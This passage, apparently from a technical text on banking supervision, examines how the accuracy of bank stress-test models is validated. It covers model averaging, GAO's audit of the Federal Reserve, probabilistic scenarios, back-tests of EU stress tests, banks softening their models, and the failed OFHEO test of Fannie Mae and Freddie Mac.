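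Gross and Población then applied the 2014 adverse scenario to the company loans of 108 banks. They compared the weighted average of their equations with individual equations for each country whose projections lay roughly halfway between the average and the upper or lower end of the range. On average, the optimistic equations gave a common equity ratio 2.8 percentage points higher than the weighted average did. Some of these equations projected that default risk would fall in the adverse scenario, which a validator would probably question. When Gross and Población required default risk to rise, the gap was still 1.7 points. The pessimistic equations gave a ratio 3.2 points lower than the weighted average did.

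For comparison, the total fall in the 2025 EU test was 3.7 points. The scope for choosing a favourable equation also varied by country. When default risk was required to rise, the gap was 5.2 points for Dutch banks and about 0.8 for German ones. The equations all fitted past data about equally well, so a validator would not have spotted a favourable choice from the usual statistics.

Gross and Población chose these equations because they were optimistic or pessimistic, so the gaps show how a bank could change its result by searching among equations, not the likely error of a typical model. The simulation also covered only company loans and set most other income to zero. Because the 2014 scenario did not occur, they could not test whether the weighted average was more accurate than any single equation.

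The average itself also calls for caution, because its weights depend on how well each equation fits past data, which is weak evidence of how the equation will behave in a crisis. If two equations fit data from calm periods about equally well, but one projects a loss rate of 2.8% and the other 5.8%, an equal average gives 4.3%. That may be a sensible compromise, but a supervisor who sees only the average doesn't learn that two acceptable equations differ by 3 percentage points, which is the most useful information. Averaging does make it harder for a bank to choose whichever equation projects the lowest losses.

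#### Rival models and expert judgement

Running several complete models on the same scenario and publishing all the results is often more informative. The models should differ in more than their list of variables. For example, one might use data on individual loans and another the bank's published accounts, and different teams might build them. In Kupiec's comparison of six models, for instance, the number of banks short of capital ranged from zero to six out of 14, depending on the model.

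It is better to treat the spread between rival models as a rough minimum for the uncertainty. The spread is not a confidence interval, because the models are not a random sample of possible models. If their forecasts differ by 3 points, they can't all be accurate to within 1 point. But close agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because the models may share the same mistake, especially if they were all fitted to the 2007–2009 crisis.

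Another option is to include expert judgement explicitly. Jacobs, Karagozoglu and Sensenbrenner do this in *Stress testing and model validation* with a Bayesian method, which combines a prior belief with data. They build the stress scenario into the prior and use the result to calculate a buffer for model risk around losses over nine quarters.

The effect of a prior depends on where it enters the model. In the example with 80 calm quarters, the data give a slope of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.06. Suppose an expert who has studied foreign crises puts the slope at 0.80, with a standard error of 0.30. Combining the two gives 0.32, close to the estimate from the calm data, because that estimate is far more precise than the expert's.

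If the model instead has a separate slope for unemployment above 7%, there are no data on that slope, so the expert's estimate of 0.80 does not change. Its 95% range is about 0.2 to 1.4. This range is wide and based entirely on judgement, but it reflects how little is known better than the narrow interval from the straight line does.

### The 2016 audit of the Federal Reserve

In its guidance on models, the Federal Reserve tells banks to assess how uncertain their models are, for instance with confidence intervals, and to manage the risk from all their models combined. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the Federal Reserve did the same for its own stress test. GAO's *Federal Reserve* (2016) found that the Federal Reserve had studied the uncertainty of individual models, but not how their combined uncertainty affected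 the projected capital ratios. At the time, the Federal Reserve could restrict a bank's dividends based on those ratios.

According to GAO, Federal Reserve staff said that the system of stress-test models was largely additive, so testing each part would capture its effect on the whole. They added that calculating confidence intervals for the capital ratios would be complex and expensive, and might have no clear use. GAO replied that the system is not additive, because some models affect both capital and risk-weighted assets.

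GAO was right about the mathematics, but this interaction is probably small. For the bank with projected capital of 9 and risk-weighted assets of 105, an extra loss of 1 lowers the capital ratio by 0.95 percentage points, and a rise in risk-weighted assets to 110 lowers it by 0.39. Together they lower it by 1.30 points, almost the same as the sum of the separate effects, 1.34.

The correlation between the models' errors matters far more, and it would be a problem even in an additive system. Suppose four models each contribute an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points of the capital ratio. The total error then has a standard deviation of 1.0 point if the four errors are independent and 2.0 points if they always move together. A supervisor can't determine which figure is closer by testing each model separately.

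GAO also found that the Federal Reserve had not decided how much uncertainty it would accept. One modelling team described a gap of 0.1 percentage points between predicted and actual default rates as small. GAO pointed out that the gap was 12% of the predicted rate and could matter for banks' capital ratios.

Another example is the model that projects banks' balance sheets, which feeds into almost all the others. Internal reviewers had recommended testing how its assumptions affected the capital ratios. The team had not done so by July 2016, partly because it regarded the assumptions as a policy decision. A validator can measure the effect of a policy decision without questioning the policy. That effect can be large, as the 4-point range from different growth rates in CLASS shows.

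The Federal Reserve generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but took more than seven years to complete the work on uncertainty. By March 2020 it had started projects but, according to GAO, had not fully carried out the recommendations. By January 2021 it had finished three projects and made substantial progress on a fourth, which included a process for testing the uncertainty of the projected ratios. In March 2024 it finalised procedures for reporting this uncertainty to its Board and for having the Board and senior staff set tolerances. GAO then closed the last of these recommendations as implemented.

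In its decision, GAO confirmed that the procedures exist but did not say how large the uncertainty is or whether the Federal Reserve has estimated it well. The Federal Reserve uses the procedures to inform its Board, not the public, and the ratios it published in 2026 still have no uncertainty ranges.

### Giving scenarios probabilities

All these intervals describe what might happen in a scenario that will probably not occur, so validators can rarely check them against actual outcomes. One proposed solution is to replace the single scenario with many, each with a probability. The forecast then applies whatever happens, so validators can score it every year.

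#### Berkowitz's proposal

In *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, Berkowitz (1999), then at the Federal Reserve Board, made an early case for assigning probabilities to stress scenarios. Banks typically had a value-at-risk model for the ordinary risks in their trading portfolios and a separate set of stress scenarios. This gave managers two forecasts and no rule for combining them. Without knowing how likely a ruinous scenario was, they could not tell whether it required a response or was too unlikely to matter.

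Berkowitz proposed putting the scenarios into the main risk model. With probability 1 − *p*, the model draws the year's economic conditions from their usual distribution. With probability *p*, it draws them from a stress distribution. Suppose losses exceed 5% of loans with probability 1% in an ordinary year and 60% in a stressed one, and *p* is 4%. The combined probability is

0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 3.4%.

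Observed losses can show this forecast to be wrong. If they exceed 5% in three of the next ten years, the model is almost certainly too optimistic. Stating *p* also requires the designers to say how severe they think their scenario is.

Years without a crisis provide little evidence about *p*, the annual probability of the stress scenario, and none about losses in a crisis. The chance of 25 years passing without the scenario is 36% if *p* is 4% and 78% if *p* is 1%, so such a period would favour the lower value of *p* only slightly.

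Berkowitz recognised that the probabilities may be subjective and that nobody can back-test a scenario that has never happened. The proposal allows *p* to change over time, which makes sense if the risk of a crisis changes, but a modeller who can adjust *p* freely can explain away most results. A validator should therefore require the modeller to record *p* before each year begins.

#### Thousands of possible futures

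*Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024), by researchers at the European Central Bank and elsewhere, describes a test that uses many scenarios instead of one or two. The test simulates the euro area economy together with about 90 banks, which hold around 70% of the banking sector's assets. The model estimates the size of past economic shocks and how they tend to occur together, then draws new combinations of them. It also varies its coefficients to reflect parameter uncertainty. Banks in the model can react by changing their lending, which affects the economy.

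The result is a probability distribution for each bank's capital ratio. A supervisor can read off the ratio that a bank has a 5% chance of falling below, or work backwards from a low ratio to the scenarios that produce it. Aikman and colleagues also use the distribution to interpret the 2023 EU-wide stress test, whose single adverse scenario had no stated probability.

Most of the width of such a distribution may come from differences between mild and severe scenarios, so it is not an interval around a stress-test result. To find out how accurate the projected ratio is in one severe scenario, a supervisor must keep that scenario fixed and vary only the coefficients, the noise and preferably the model.

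The validator can back-test the forecast distribution by recording the percentile at which each year's outcome falls. If the forecasts are correct, over many years the outcomes will spread evenly across the percentiles, with about one in 20 in the lowest 5%. But even with a correct model, there is a 36% chance that no outcome will fall in the lowest 5% in 20 independent years (0.95²⁰). As with value-at-risk, counting rare events works only with many observations.

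Running many simulations can cover every scenario the model is able to generate, but the claim by Aikman and colleagues that it ensures "that no scenarios are missed" seems too strong. The sizes of the model's shocks are estimated from history, so a kind of crisis absent from that history will have little or no weight, however many simulations are run. Varying the coefficients doesn't help if the equations leave out the mechanism behind the crisis, such as a deposit run.

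#### Scoring the scenario that occurs

*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, September 2026) starts from the observation that some scenario occurs every day, even if it is a mild one. The paper looks at tables that show how much a trading portfolio would gain or lose if, say, share prices fell by 5% and expected volatility rose by 10 points. The following day, a validator can run the previous day's model on the actual movements in prices and volatility, then compare the result with the portfolio's actual gain or loss. This conditional back-test produces a new observation every trading day.

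They use these observations to correct the intervals. Suppose the target is a 90% interval, so the accepted rate of misses is 10%. After each day, the method adjusts the miss rate that it requests from the underlying model:

new rate = old rate + γ × (0.10 − miss),

where *miss* is 1 if the gain fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the requested rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next interval. A success raises it to 10.1%, which narrows the next one slightly. If the model is overconfident, repeated misses will widen the intervals until about 90% of them contain the outcome.

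The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the underlying model is wrong. After *T* days, the share of intervals that contained the outcome differs from 90% by at most

(0.9 + γ) ÷ (*T* × γ).

With an adaptation rate γ of 0.01 and 10,000 days of data, the interval's actual coverage differs from its target by at most 0.9 percentage points. Yearly capital ratios provide far too few observations for such a tight limit. With 25 years of data and a faster rate of 0.1, the maximum difference is 40 points, so a "90%" interval could contain the outcome only half the time and still meet the guarantee.

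The guarantee also applies only to the average over all days. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated option portfolio and a model that badly understates market noise. Their intervals were meant to contain the outcome 50% of the time. Without correction, they did so between 2% and 19% of the time, depending on the scenario. With a typical amount of correction, the range was 25% to 69%. The correction removed much of the overconfidence but left the intervals too narrow in some scenarios and too wide in others.

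Cai and colleagues' other method gives more weight to past days that resemble the scenario. In the same example, it succeeded between 40% and 53% of the time. In a more realistic simulation, with 4,000 test days and a target of 90%, its best version reached 90.0%, with intervals about half as wide as those from a simpler method that added past errors to the usual table. These results come from simulated markets and one-day gains. The method also needs past days that resemble the scenario, and Cai and colleagues warn that its guarantee may fail for scenarios far outside the historical data. A severe recession is far outside the data for a model fitted to calm years.

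#### What ordinary years leave untested

Scoring forecasts in ordinary years can show that a model is bad. If a bank's 90% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes in calm years, there is no reason to trust them in a recession. Regular scoring also reveals errors in the starting data, the income forecasts and the modelled response to small economic changes, long before a crisis, when those errors would be more costly.

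A good average coverage rate can hide a complete failure in the crisis forecasts, which are the ones that matter for judging whether a bank has enough capital. Suppose 990 of 1,000 forecasts are for ordinary conditions and ten are for a crisis. If 900 of the ordinary intervals contain the outcome and none of the crisis intervals do, the overall coverage rate is still 90%.

Scores that account for the size of each miss would penalise this model more, but only after the crisis had happened. Until then, ordinary years barely test three parts of the forecast: how likely a severe recession is, how losses respond to conditions outside the data, and how much errors at different banks move together under stress.

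Cai and colleagues suggest dividing scenarios into groups and correcting the intervals separately for each group, so that intervals that work on ordinary days don't mask failures on extreme ones. For a trading portfolio, a group of large market falls might contain dozens of days over a few decades. For capital ratios, the equivalent group would contain the crisis of 2007–2009 and perhaps one or two milder episodes.

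## Checking published European results against later losses

An outsider usually can't rerun a bank's stress-test model on the economic path that occurred, and so can't separate the model's errors from the effect of the economy differing from the scenario. But banks in the EU publish projected loss rates for both the baseline and the adverse scenario, by year and country, which lets an outsider estimate how strongly a bank's projected losses respond to the economy. In *Back-testing European stress tests*, Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) used these projections to build approximate copies of the banks' models for the 2014 test and run them on the actual economy.

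### Recovering a bank's sensitivity to the economy

The method has five steps:

1. Collect the published loss rates. Each bank reports up to ten countries, three years and two scenarios, with separate figures for companies and retail customers. The 2014 test supplied about 5,900 loss rates.
2. Summarise each country's economy in each year and scenario as a single number.
3. Fit an equation that links this number to the loss rates.
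4. Put the actual economy of 2014 and 2015 into the equation to get a predicted loss rate for each bank in each country, and average these according to how much the bank lends there.
5. Compare the prediction with the provisions for bad loans in the bank's accounts, as a percentage of its loans.

The single number for the economy is

*y* = 0.64 × growth + 0.48 × inflation − 0.60 × change in unemployment.

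The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that captures as much of their joint movement as possible (here 63%). The equation for the loss rate *l* is

ln(*l* ÷ (1 − *l*)) = α + β × θ × *y*,

where α reflects the bank's general level of losses, β is the bank's sensitivity to the economy, and θ is the sensitivity of the country where the borrowers are. Estimating a separate sensitivity for every bank in every country would take 122 × 28 = 3,416 coefficients for each kind of loan. Multiplying a bank's sensitivity by a country's reduces this to 150. The equation explains about half of the variation in the published loss rates.

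The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a loss, which keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%. When loss rates are low, a given worsening of the economy therefore raises them by roughly the same proportion, whatever their starting level.

This simplified example uses growth alone. In the 2014 test, growth averaged 1.92% in the baseline scenario and −0.92% in the adverse one. Suppose a bank published loss rates of 0.6% and 1.0% for these scenarios. The log odds are −5.11 and −4.60, so each percentage point of lost growth adds 0.51 ÷ 2.84 = 0.18. If growth turns out to be 1.0%, or 0.92 points below the baseline, the log odds are −5.11 + 0.92 × 0.18 = −4.94, which gives a loss rate of about 0.71%.

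If the bank then reports provisions of 0.9%, its losses are 0.3 points above its baseline projection. The weaker economy accounts for 0.11 points according to the bank's published figures, and the other 0.19 points are unexplained.

Log odds are easy to misread. Camara and colleagues write that a 1-point fall in French growth raises the loss rate on French loans by 28 basis points, or 0.28 percentage points. But in their equation, the same fall raises the log odds by 0.28, which would raise a loss rate from 0.6% to 0.79%, an increase of 0.19 points.

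### The 2014 test

The 2014 test covered 123 banks. Camara and colleagues excluded 32 of them from the back-test because the test had let these banks shrink their balance sheets under restructuring plans approved by the European Commission. The exclusion makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out a quarter of the banks, probably including many of the weakest, since all 32 had received state support after the 2008 crisis. As a result, the back-test's results by country include no Greek banks.

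The banks' baseline projections were a reasonable guide to later losses, explaining 29% of the variation in provisions. When Camara and colleagues added their own predictions, the share explained rose to 58% and the baseline projections no longer contributed anything.

They then tested whether the predictions could explain why a bank's losses differed from its baseline projection. This used the regression

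provisions − baseline loss = *a* + *b* × (predicted loss − baseline loss).

If the recovered sensitivities are right, *a* should be zero and *b* should be one. A *b* above one means that actual losses moved further from the baseline than predicted. The results for the 2014 and 2011 tests are below, with the intercept *a* in percentage points of loans.

| | 2014 test, losses in 2014 | 2014 test, losses in 2015 | 2011 test, losses in 2011 | 2011 test, losses in 2012 |
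|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope *b* (standard error) | 1.43 (0.17) | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.82 (0.61) | 0.53 (0.40) |
| Intercept *a* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Deviations from baseline explained | 43% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| Banks | 91 | 89 | 60 | 62 |

Camara and colleagues conclude that the coefficients are close to one, as they should be if the test is unbiased. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), another version of the study from the same month, calls the tests "informative and unbiased on average".

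The results for 2015 fit this description, but those for 2014 do not. The 2014 slope of 1.43 is 2.5 standard errors above one, and the intercept is clearly above zero. A bank with a predicted loss 0.1 points above its baseline projection would, on average, have reported a loss 0.44 points above it. The 43% fit is measured after the regression multiplies each prediction by 1.43 and adds 0.3 points, so 2014 had the less accurate predictions despite its better fit. One possible reason is the review of banks' assets that preceded the 2014 test, which may have led banks to recognise old losses that year.

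The predictions also appear to have been too low on average. Over 2013 to 2015, the median prediction was 0.49% of loans, close to the median provision of 0.52%. But the mean provision was 1.15%, compared with a mean prediction of 0.75%, because some banks lost far more than predicted. The largest provision was 25% of loans, while the largest prediction was 5%.

#### How much of the fit comes from the economy?

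As with the loss forecasts in the Basel Committee's data, the predictions could match lasting differences between banks even if they are wrong about the response to the economy. In an appendix to the study, Camara and colleagues also ran their equation on 2013, before the test began. The predictions explained 45% of the variation in provisions that year, about the same as in 2015, so lasting differences between banks probably account for much of the fit in all three years.

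Subtracting the baseline projection should remove most of these differences, which makes the regression on deviations a better test. But it still doesn't isolate the response to the economy, because the equation only approximates a bank's published loss rates. Its prediction would differ from the bank's baseline projection even if the economy followed the baseline exactly. If the equation smooths out an odd figure in the baseline projection, the prediction may improve for reasons unrelated to the economy.

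A validator repeating the study could deal with this by running the equation on both the baseline economy and the actual one, and using the difference between the two predictions. Including the previous year's provisions as a no-change forecast, which Camara and colleagues did not do, would also help.

#### Countries with weaker banks

For the whole sample, Camara and colleagues found no consistent pattern by bank size and no sign that the test favoured the nine state-owned banks they could check. They did find differences between countries. Relative to the average error for all banks, losses were higher than predicted by 0.79 percentage points in Italy and 0.31 in Spain, and lower than predicted by 0.26 in Germany, 0.30 in France and 0.46 in the United Kingdom.

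The underestimates tended to be larger in countries with weaker banking systems, defined as those with higher projected losses in the baseline scenario. The correlation was 0.38 using retail loans and 0.19 using company loans. The scenarios were no milder in these countries, and Camara and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the loss estimates there were somewhat lenient.

Leniency is a plausible explanation, but the correlation could also arise without it. Suppose actual losses are 40% above the prediction everywhere. A country with a predicted loss rate of 0.5% then has losses of 0.7%, an error of 0.2 percentage points. A country with a predicted rate of 2.0% has losses of 2.8%, an error of 0.8 percentage points. The weaker country has the larger error even though the test underestimated losses by the same proportion in both. Dividing actual losses by predicted losses, instead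 of subtracting, would help tell the two explanations apart.

The approximate copies may also be worse for some countries. For Hungary, the fitted equation has the wrong sign, so faster growth raises predicted losses. The Hungarian result rests on a single bank and is the largest underestimate in the study, at 4.2 points.

### Small shocks and large ones

In 2014 and 2015, the typical country did slightly better than the baseline. Median growth was 0.24 points above it and median unemployment 0.48 points below, whereas the adverse scenario had growth 2.84 points below the baseline on average. A few countries did worse, with growth as much as 3.2 points below the baseline in a single year, but most of the evidence concerns the response to small shocks.

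Such shocks make it hard to detect a bank that understates its losses in the adverse scenario. Suppose the bank in the example should have published an adverse loss rate of 1.0% but published 0.8%. This nearly halves the sensitivity that the method recovers. With growth 0.24 points above the baseline, the correct sensitivity gives a predicted loss rate of 0.57% and the understated one gives 0.59%. With growth of 1.0%, the predictions are 0.71% and 0.66%. Provisions vary for other reasons by far more than these differences, so the method can't detect understatement by an individual bank. It could detect understatement by many banks, because the slope *b* would then be well above one.

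Even a slope of exactly one would support only the part of the curve that the economy reached. As with the two invented loss equations, data from years of growth can't show whether losses would jump once output shrinks.

Only inflation moved as far as in the adverse scenario. It averaged about 1.4 points below the baseline, compared with 1.1 points in the scenario. Camara and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to commodity prices. In their equation, low inflation is a sign of a weak economy, so it raised the predicted losses, but cheap oil could have helped many borrowers. They report similar results from several other versions of the equation, but all include inflation too.

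### The 2011 test

After the 2011 test, the euro area's debt crisis worsened in the second half of the year. Camara and colleagues applied the same method to that test and got much weaker results. Their predictions explained only 7% of the deviations from the baseline in 2011 and 1% in 2012. In 2012, provisions also exceeded the amount the equation could explain by 1.1% of loans.

The banks' baseline projections still helped to rank them, but they were too optimistic. If one bank's projected baseline loss was 1 point higher than another's, its actual loss was about 1.8 points higher.

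Camara and colleagues attribute the improvement between 2011 and 2014 to better supervision. The European Central Bank was much more involved in checking the 2014 results, and by then Europe had some arrangements for rescuing a country's banks. They cite a theory by Faria e Castro, Martinez and Philippon that a government can make its test more revealing if it has enough money to support weak banks. Without that money, it has reason to fear that bad results will start a bank run.

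The comparison can't establish this, because two other things changed. The 2011 results gave loss rates only for each bank as a whole, not by country. Each bank therefore supplied only four loss rates for each kind of loan (two years under two scenarios), and the copies of the banks' models were much cruder. This made the estimates imprecise. The slope of 0.82 has a standard error of 0.61, so it is compatible with both zero and one.

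The economy was also worse after the 2011 test than after the 2014 one. If banks' models work for small shocks but not for large ones, the same method would give good results for the 2014 test and poor results for the 2011 one, even if the tests were equally good. This explanation is the more worrying one for a validator.

### Share prices as a check

Provisions give one observation per bank per year, but share prices react every day, so Camara and colleagues also tested whether investors' reactions matched the recovered sensitivities. They used 949 announcements from 2013 and 2014 in which growth, inflation or unemployment differed from economists' forecasts. For each of 45 listed banks, they calculated how much the news changed the predicted losses.

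When the news raised a bank's predicted losses by 1% of its common equity, its share price fell by about 0.3% that day, after adjusting for the overall market. Camara and colleagues could not tell whether investors had learned the sensitivities from the test or already knew them. Most of these announcements came before the EBA published the results in October 2014, so investors must have relied on other information. That makes the agreement between share prices and the test's predictions more useful as an independent check, though it supports the ranking of banks more than the size of their predicted losses.

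They also built a share index for each bank from the stock markets of the countries where it lends. The general European index explained 15% of the daily movements in banks' share prices. An index that weighted each country's market by the bank's lending there explained 30%, and adding the sensitivities from the stress test raised this only to 32%. Most of the improvement came from knowing where a bank lends, which doesn't require a stress test.

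Investors' reactions to test results are weaker evidence of accuracy. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, by Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, covers 12 American and European tests from 2010 to 2018 and finds that banks' share prices rose more than usual after the banks passed. But investors would also welcome a pass from an inaccurate test if it let the bank pay higher dividends.

#### Good losses, poor capital requirements

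A stress test can rank banks' losses correctly and still misjudge how much capital they need. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014) found that the 2011 European test did both. They compared its projections with the fall in banks' share prices from the end of June to the end of December 2011. Unusually, one part of the adverse scenario roughly came true over that period. The main euro area share index fell by 21%, and the scenario had assumed a fall of 15%.

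The ranking of banks by projected loss matched their ranking by market loss well. Much of this reflects size, since large banks lose more money in any downturn. Banks' market values before the crisis had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their later losses in value, close to the 0.83 for Acharya and colleagues' market-based forecast. But among the 15 or so largest banks, where size matters less, the stress test's projected losses predicted the ranking better than the market-based forecast did.

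Including projected income made the results worse. Many banks projected to remain profitable suffered some of the largest market losses, so projected net losses correlated negatively with market losses.

The required capital was further off. The test compared each bank's capital with 5% of its risk-weighted assets, and found an average surplus even at banks that investors considered fragile. Acharya and colleagues compared this with a measure called SRISK, which estimates how much capital a bank would need if world share prices fell by 40% in six months. For European banks it is

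SRISK = 5.5% × (debt + market value in the crisis) − market value in the crisis.

Suppose a bank has total assets of 1,000, risk-weighted assets of 300 and debt of 960. Its capital after the stress test is 40, and its shares would be worth 20 in the crisis.

| Method | Capital needed | Capital available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of risk-weighted assets | 15 | 40 | Surplus of 25 |
| 5.5% of total assets | 55 | 40 | Shortfall of 15 |
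| SRISK | 53.9 | 20 | Shortfall of 33.9 |

For the 53 European banks in both datasets, the official method gave a total shortfall of €1.2 billion and SRISK gave €886 billion. Replacing 5% of risk-weighted assets with 5.5% of total assets, while keeping the test's own projections of capital, raised the official figure to €390 billion. It also changed the ranking of the banks, moving the rank correlation between the test's capital shortfalls and SRISK from −0.79 to +0.68.

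SRISK is also a model estimate, so a disagreement with it does not prove that the stress test was wrong. It depends heavily on a bank's size and debt, and it assumes a severe 40% fall in share prices. However, later events give SRISK some independent support. Dexia needed a rescue in October 2011, although the July test had shown it with a surplus of €7.9 billion, and in December the EBA asked banks to build up €115 billion of extra capital.

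A higher threshold alone would not have solved the problem. Acharya and colleagues calculate that requiring capital of 9% of risk-weighted assets would have produced a total shortfall of €139 billion but still left Dexia with a surplus. They blame the risk weights, which were too low for some assets, notably government bonds. In the 2011 test, capital ratios fell mainly because risk-weighted assets rose, yet the stressed risk weights were uncorrelated with how risky banks proved to be. A validator who checks only the loss models would miss this error in the risk weights.

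### Did banks adjust their models to the scenario?

Banks in the EU test can change their models from one test to the next. Using the same approach as Camara and colleagues, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) studied these changes in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. They recovered approximate models for 50 banks from the 2014 test and again from the 2016 test, then applied each set of models to the other year's scenario and loans.

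| | Losses with 2014 models (€ billion) | Losses with 2016 models (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 adverse scenario and loans | 254 | 387 |
| 2016 adverse scenario and loans | 237 | 179 |

In both years, banks' models projected lower losses than the other year's models would have. The changes also varied suspiciously between banks, as a bank's new model tended to reduce its projected losses if the new scenario would have raised them under its old model. This pattern remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in the riskiness of each bank's loans. Reductions were larger at banks that relied more on internal models to calculate risk weights, which gave them more freedom to make changes.

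On average, the model changes lowered losses in the 2016 adverse scenario by 2.8% of a bank's common equity, or by 1.7% after allowing for changes in risk. For a bank with a common equity ratio of 12%, the smaller figure equals only about 0.2 percentage points of the ratio. The average for the ten banks with the largest reductions was 15% of common equity, or about 1.8 percentage points for a bank with the same ratio.

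Investors' reactions are consistent with some banks having softened their models. In the two trading days after the 2016 results came out, shares rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more. The cost of insuring against these banks' default also seemed to rise, though the evidence is weaker. That cost should have fallen if investors had thought the loans were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would allow higher dividends but leave less protection for the banks' lenders.

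#### Other explanations for the pattern

The recovered models are approximations, and their errors could produce some of the same results. Each set of models fits its own year's scenario best, because the data come from that scenario. Applied to another scenario, the models will overestimate losses at some banks and underestimate them at others. In a logistic equation these errors don't cancel. If the correct loss is 10 at each of two banks, and the equation doubles one and halves the other, the total is 25 instead of 20. Swapping the models would therefore tend to raise total projected losses even if no bank had tried to lower them.

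The comparison between banks has a similar problem. Niepmann and Stebunovs have to estimate what a bank's 2014 model would have projected for the 2016 scenario, and they use this estimate to measure the effects of both the new scenario and the new model. If the estimate is too high, the bank will appear both to have faced a harsher scenario and to have softened its model. They report very similar results when they measure the model changes on the 2014 scenario instead, so such errors are less likely to explain the whole pattern.

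Some of the changes may also have come from supervisors, who review banks' projections and can require adjustments before publication. Niepmann and Stebunovs could not separate these changes from the ones banks chose to make themselves.

The 2016 models were not clearly worse than the 2014 models at predicting actual losses. For 2013 to 2016, the 2014 models explained 48% of the variation in banks' reported loss rates and the 2016 models explained 50%. Reported loss rates were well above the predictions from both years' models, which Niepmann and Stebunovs attribute to different definitions in the accounting data. Their comparison therefore tests how well the models rank banks, but not whether they predict the right level of losses.

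A good back-test of the 2014 models is weak evidence of the 2016 test's accuracy if banks have since changed the models. As a simple check, a supervisor can run the old model on the new scenario and ask the bank to explain why its results differ from the new model's. The supervisor can do this with the real models instead of approximations.

### Extending the method to other tests

In *How demanding and consistent is the 2018 stress test design*, a report for the European Parliament, Haselmann and Wahrenburg (2018) used the recovered 2016 models to forecast the 2018 test results five months before they were due. With the banks' 2016 loans, the models forecast €136 billion of credit losses in the 2018 adverse scenario, compared with €160 billion in the 2016 one.

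The 2018 scenario had the deepest fall in GDP relative to the baseline of any EU test up to then, so the lower losses were a surprise. Haselmann and Wahrenburg point out that unemployment had fallen by about 2 percentage points since 2016, which left it lower in the new adverse scenario than in the old one. The new scenario also did less damage to the banks that the 2016 scenario had hit hardest. A larger fall in GDP therefore does not always mean larger losses, because a scenario's severity depends on which economic variables the banks' models respond to.

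The forecast assumes that banks kept their 2016 models, so any difference between the forecast and the published results is a rough measure of how much the models changed. But part of it could come from new accounting rules for loan losses, which took effect in 2018.

Kovner and Philippon applied the back-test to American data in a 2016 manuscript that Camara and colleagues cite as unpublished. The American test provides less information for the back-test because all banks face the same national scenario. In the EU test the scenario differs by country, so the results for a bank that lends in ten countries show its response to ten different recessions.

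The 2018 EU test may offer a better check on large shocks than the 2014 one, since its three-year horizon ended in 2020, when the pandemic caused a deep recession. But governments guaranteed loans and let many borrowers postpone payments that year, which would again make it hard to separate the effect of policy support from model error.

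## Stress tests in force before the 2008 crisis

Supervisors were already running some stress tests when the 2007–2009 crisis began. The modellers chose their equations and scenarios before seeing the losses, so these tests avoid the hindsight problem of later back-tests against the crisis. The best-documented one set a capital requirement for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy or guarantee home mortgages.

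### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law had created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which applied for 24 quarters, from the third quarter of 2002 to mid-2008. In 2002 the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the companies met this standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

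Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe how the test worked:

1. OFHEO estimated the probability that a borrower would default or repay early. The inputs included the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the house was worth.
2. It applied these equations to the companies' existing mortgages over ten bad years. House prices followed their path in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Interest rates rose sharply in one run and fell sharply in another.
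3. It calculated the capital each company needed to stay solvent throughout, took the worse of the two runs, and added 30% for management and operational failures.

The law also required the companies to hold a fixed minimum of capital, equal to 2.5% of their assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. For Freddie Mac, the capital requirement from the stress test was less than 2% of assets throughout 2003 to 2007, while the fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, so the test never determined how much capital the company had to hold.

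Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had only just met the requirement in 2003. The test still showed a comfortable surplus at the end of March 2008. On 6 September the federal government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. Its support eventually reached $187.5 billion.

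#### Defaults four to five times the forecast

OFHEO had published every equation and coefficient, so Frame and colleagues could run a conditional back-test of the original model using the actual paths of house prices and interest rates. They used commercial data on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008. The model predicted about 0.5% for both years. It had also predicted too few defaults in earlier, calmer years, though the errors were small between 2002 and 2006. A routine back-test before the crisis could have shown OFHEO that the model was predicting too few defaults, but not how large the error would become.

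The model also greatly overestimated early repayments in 2008 and 2009. This probably made its default forecasts over longer horizons worse, because a loan wrongly counted as repaid can no longer default in the forecast.

OFHEO had estimated the coefficients from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. In its default equation, the coefficient is 0.233 for loans of more than 90% of a house's value and −1.150 for loans of 60% or less. This implies that the first group was about four times as likely to default (e^1.383 ≈ 4). When the same equation is estimated with data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio is 16.

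When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. The new forecasts were also no longer too low before 2006. However, they rose later than actual defaults, because bad loans had to enter the data before they could affect the estimates.

Frame and colleagues then added credit scores, loan documentation, and county unemployment and house prices to the model. This version predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but overpredicted defaults after that. Most of the improvement came from the county unemployment and house price data. Credit scores and missing documentation, the usual signs of careless lending, made little difference to the forecasts.

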